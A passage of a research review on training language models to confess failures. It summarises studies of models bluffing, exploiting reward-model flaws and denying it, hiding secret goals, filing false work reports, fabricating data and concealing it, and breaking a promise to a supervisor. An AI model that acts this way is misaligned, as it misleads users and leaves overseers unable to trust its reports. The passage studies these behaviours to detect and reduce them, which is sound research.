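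Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a more exact condition for when training favours honesty. Their models solved logic problems by choosing between a verdict that they could support with a checkable certificate and one that nothing could verify. The second was a bluff when the first was correct. To a first approximation, a GRPO update makes the model more honest when

p × r/b > 1 + κ

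Here p is how often the checker accepts the model's certificates, with more weight on problems where the model still gives both verdicts. The ratio r/b is the reward for the checkable verdict divided by the reward for the uncheckable one, and κ measures how strongly the problems on which the uncheckable verdict is right push the model toward that verdict. If the checker accepts half the certificates and κ is 0.2, the reward for the honest verdict has to be more than 2.4 times the reward for the bluff.

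The timing of the reward also mattered. When Bottman and Oblomkov started with a high reward for honesty and then lowered it, the model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. The same model trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% honest after 160 steps. A developer might therefore set a high reward for admissions while the model is still learning to write ones that the judge accepts. But if the reward is too high, the model gives the "honest" verdict where it is wrong, which in confession training would mean more false confessions.

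In one set of runs where honesty collapsed, the model stopped reporting the right verdict, but a simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to its internal states before training could still detect that verdict in them.

### Models that cannot check their own work

A model can also write a false confession because it doesn't know that it made a mistake. OpenAI found that almost all of its model's failures to confess came from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its error.

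A small replication by a researcher who blogs as abhishuoza supports this explanation. Qwen3-8B had to write a five-sentence paragraph, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. A smaller Qwen model scored the main answer, and a word-counting program scored the confession. Over 100 training steps, the share of paragraphs with exactly the right sentence lengths stayed at 10% or below, but the confessions became more truthful.

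abhishuoza then had untrained models number every word before writing a confession. This removed most of the false confessions. Larger models were more likely to do such a count without being told to, which also suggests that the smaller ones had failed to check their work. However, the instruction to count also tells a model that the reviewer cares about the count. abhishuoza thinks this is unlikely to explain the result at this scale but could matter with more capable models.

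abhishuoza also compared OLMo-3-7B across successive stages of training. The model's ability to verify word counts fell after it was trained directly on preference pairs, and rose significantly after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. This is one model on one task, so it is only a hint that preference training can make self-reports less accurate without teaching a model to hide anything.

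The replication doesn't test whether honesty is the easiest way to satisfy a judge, because the confession's reward came from a program that couldn't be fooled. The bracketed numbers were also less suspicious than in OpenAI's experiment. abhishuoza couldn't get the model to discover the trick by itself, so told it in the prompt to put the word count after each sentence. The model put the requested length there instead, perhaps out of confusion.

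The model still confessed honestly when a system prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against a score. But it admitted only about 3% of its failures when the prompt ordered it to always claim full compliance.

Coding agents often make such mistakes without noticing them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The agent re-examined its code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the code discarded every command because each one began with a comment. If someone had asked for a confession right after the first report, the agent would probably have said that it had fixed the problem.

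Statistical mistakes present the same difficulty. An assistant that mistook the 20-patient trial for a null result could honestly say in its confession that it had followed every instruction. Asking it to calculate the trial's power before confessing might help, as counting the sentences did.

### Training a model to admit factual errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a simpler method that needs no reward model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the assistant answers a factual question correctly or incorrectly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly.

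They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret goal. For example, it had to book travel for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, however expensive the flights. Before fine-tuning, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards, questioning it identified the secret goals almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no missed goals and no false alarms. The false alarm rate was at most 1%. Fine-tuning didn't significantly change how often the model achieved the secret goal.

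Such a large effect from a few hundred trivia questions is impressive, but the secret goals were written in the model's instructions. The model reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. To admit a failed analysis, an assistant must instead work out what happened.

Li and colleagues also found that the admissions a model is trained to make have to match what it believes. They used very hard questions that the model consistently answered with the same wrong answer. Training it to call those answers false mostly removed its willingness to admit secret goals, while training it to call them true, as it presumably believed, restored much of that willingness. A developer who labels admissions with an answer key could therefore weaken honesty by making the model confess to errors it can't detect. This could easily happen with null results if the key came from a later,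 larger trial.

After fine-tuning, when a user's request conflicted with a system instruction, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to training the model to give false answers. But training only on the admissions, with the false answers already written into the conversation, largely removed the benefit of fine-tuning.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) avoid such side effects by putting the honest reviewer in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on after the main model has answered. They tested it on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit fictional flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. The original model never admitted the exploits. With the adapter on, it flagged 96.6% of the responses that contained an exploit and passed 95.3%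 of those that didn't.

An ordinary Llama model reading the same responses flagged only 46.1%, so the adapter seems to have used information that wasn't in the text. The results are for the best of several prompts, and each version was trained only once. The adapter can't make the main answer more honest, because it is off while the model writes that answer.

### Asking for a record without training

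The experiment closest to testing how a model reports a null result involved no training. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave gpt-5.6-sol 100 logs of an agent's work. In each log, a first query returned data, a broader query never returned, and the user then asked something that only the broader query could answer. The right response was to say that the answer wasn't available yet.

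In one condition, the model had to add a structured record to its response, with a section for anything unresolved. An AI judge sorted the main answers:

| Request | Ignores the missing data | Answers anyway, with a caveat | Says it can't answer yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Add a record of unresolved items | 70 | 26 | 4 |

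The last column is unreliable, because Rocchia checked 15 verdicts of that kind and agreed with only 11. The judge was much more reliable at distinguishing between ignoring the missing data and mentioning it, and agreed with Rocchia in 46 of 48 cases.

The model mentioned the missing query in the record for only 30 of the 100 logs. For the other 70, it wrote that nothing remained open. Whenever it mentioned the gap in the record, it also mentioned it in the answer, so the record never revealed anything the answer had left out. Yet when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs he tested.

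This shows that adding a field for unresolved problems isn't enough, but trained confessions may not fail in the same way. The model wrote the record together with its answer, without any reward for honesty, and may have just kept the two consistent. Rocchia also designed the format of the record, and declares this as a conflict of interest. Rocchia recommends using the log to check any claim that nothing is unresolved, since a query without a result is easy to find there.

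### Whether honesty spreads to the main answer

The evidence so far suggests that confession training often doesn't make a model's main answers more honest, even though it changes the same weights that produce them. In OpenAI's word-count experiment, the main answers fooled the judge more often while the confessions became more honest. The model that Li and colleagues trained pursued its secret goals as successfully as before.

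Honesty may carry over more easily from ordinary answers to self-reports than the other way around. Dietz and colleagues cite Anthropic research finding that training a model to be more honest in ordinary chats can also improve its self-reports. In Rocchia's experiment, far more answers mentioned the missing data when the request was for honesty in the answer itself than when it was for a separate record.

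A model might also learn to be honest only where its honesty is graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers took a model from late in a reinforcement learning run and trained it on synthetic documents in which its grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that would help it finish a coding task. By the end of the training on these documents, it broke the promise 87% of the time. The experiment didn't involve confessions, but a model like this could learn to be honest in a confession and keep overclaiming in an answer whose reward favours overclaiming.

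### Getting the admission to the reader

An honest confession in the developer's logs doesn't help the doctor who reads only "The new dose lowered pressure by 6 mmHg more". OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. In December 2025 it described the method as a proof of concept, and a month later Barak and colleagues were still looking forward to testing it at a larger scale. They suggested adding confessions to all of the company's reinforcement learning environments, which is possible because the judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model complied.

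Such a report is clearly needed. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为"*, a Chinese news report by 李 on the disclosure, describes a model that couldn't find the data it needed, made up plausible historical values and hid this until someone asked directly. A routine request for a confession might have brought the admission sooner. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of the 435 coding-agent reports they sampled, so such problems aren't confined to rare incidents.

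An application could show the confession next to the answer. It could also hold back an answer when the model confesses to a failed analysis, and ask the model to rewrite it. Neither changes the rewards during training. A developer could also read the confessions from training in bulk to find and repair tasks that reward false claims.

Lowering an answer's reward because of its confession would be riskier. In the example above, deducting more than 0.6 for a confessed fabrication would make disclosing the failure score higher than fabricating a result, as the developer wants. But confessing would then have consequences, and the deduction would also favour fabrications that the model doesn't confess to.

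Another option is to have a separate model check the answer against the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this, using GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim. On 419 reports, its macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) was 93%, about 13 points higher than when the same model was just asked to find unfaithful claims. A developer could use such a detector to judge confessions or to score the main report directly.

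The confession format would also need some changes for null results. It asks whether the answer met each of the user's objectives, so it has the same weakness as Rubric A. A model could mark a correct null report as a failure because it didn't name a better dose. Questions based on Rubric B would be safer. An honest confession about the 20-patient trial would then admit that the trial couldn't reliably detect a useful difference, even if the main answer had presented the result as null.
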